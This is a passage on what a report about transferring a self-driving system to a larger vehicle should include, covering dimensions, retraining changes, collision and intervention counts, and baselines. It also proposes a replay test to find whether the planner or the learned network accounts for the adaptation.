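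A report on a transfer to a larger vehicle would be much more useful if it included:

- the width, length, wheelbase and overhangs of both vehicles, with any trailers, and the range of each dimension in real and simulated training
- all changes made for the new vehicle, including new data, retraining, controller settings and sensor positions
- the parts of the system that receive the vehicle's dimensions
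- the number of tight turns and narrow gaps attempted, with a count of collisions, kerb strikes, interventions and unnecessary stops
- results for the old vehicle on the same routes and, ideally, for a specialist trained on the new one

Most of this would not require a company to reveal its network or its training data. Vehicle dimensions are usually in the manufacturer's brochure.

Developers could also test which part of a modular system adapts to vehicle size without more driving. They could replay recorded sensor data from the new truck twice, giving the old truck's dimensions first to only the learned network and then to only the planner, while the other component kept the correct ones. If the planned path changed only when the planner had the wrong dimensions, that would suggest the transfer succeeded because of the planner's geometry rather than the network's ability to extrapolate.
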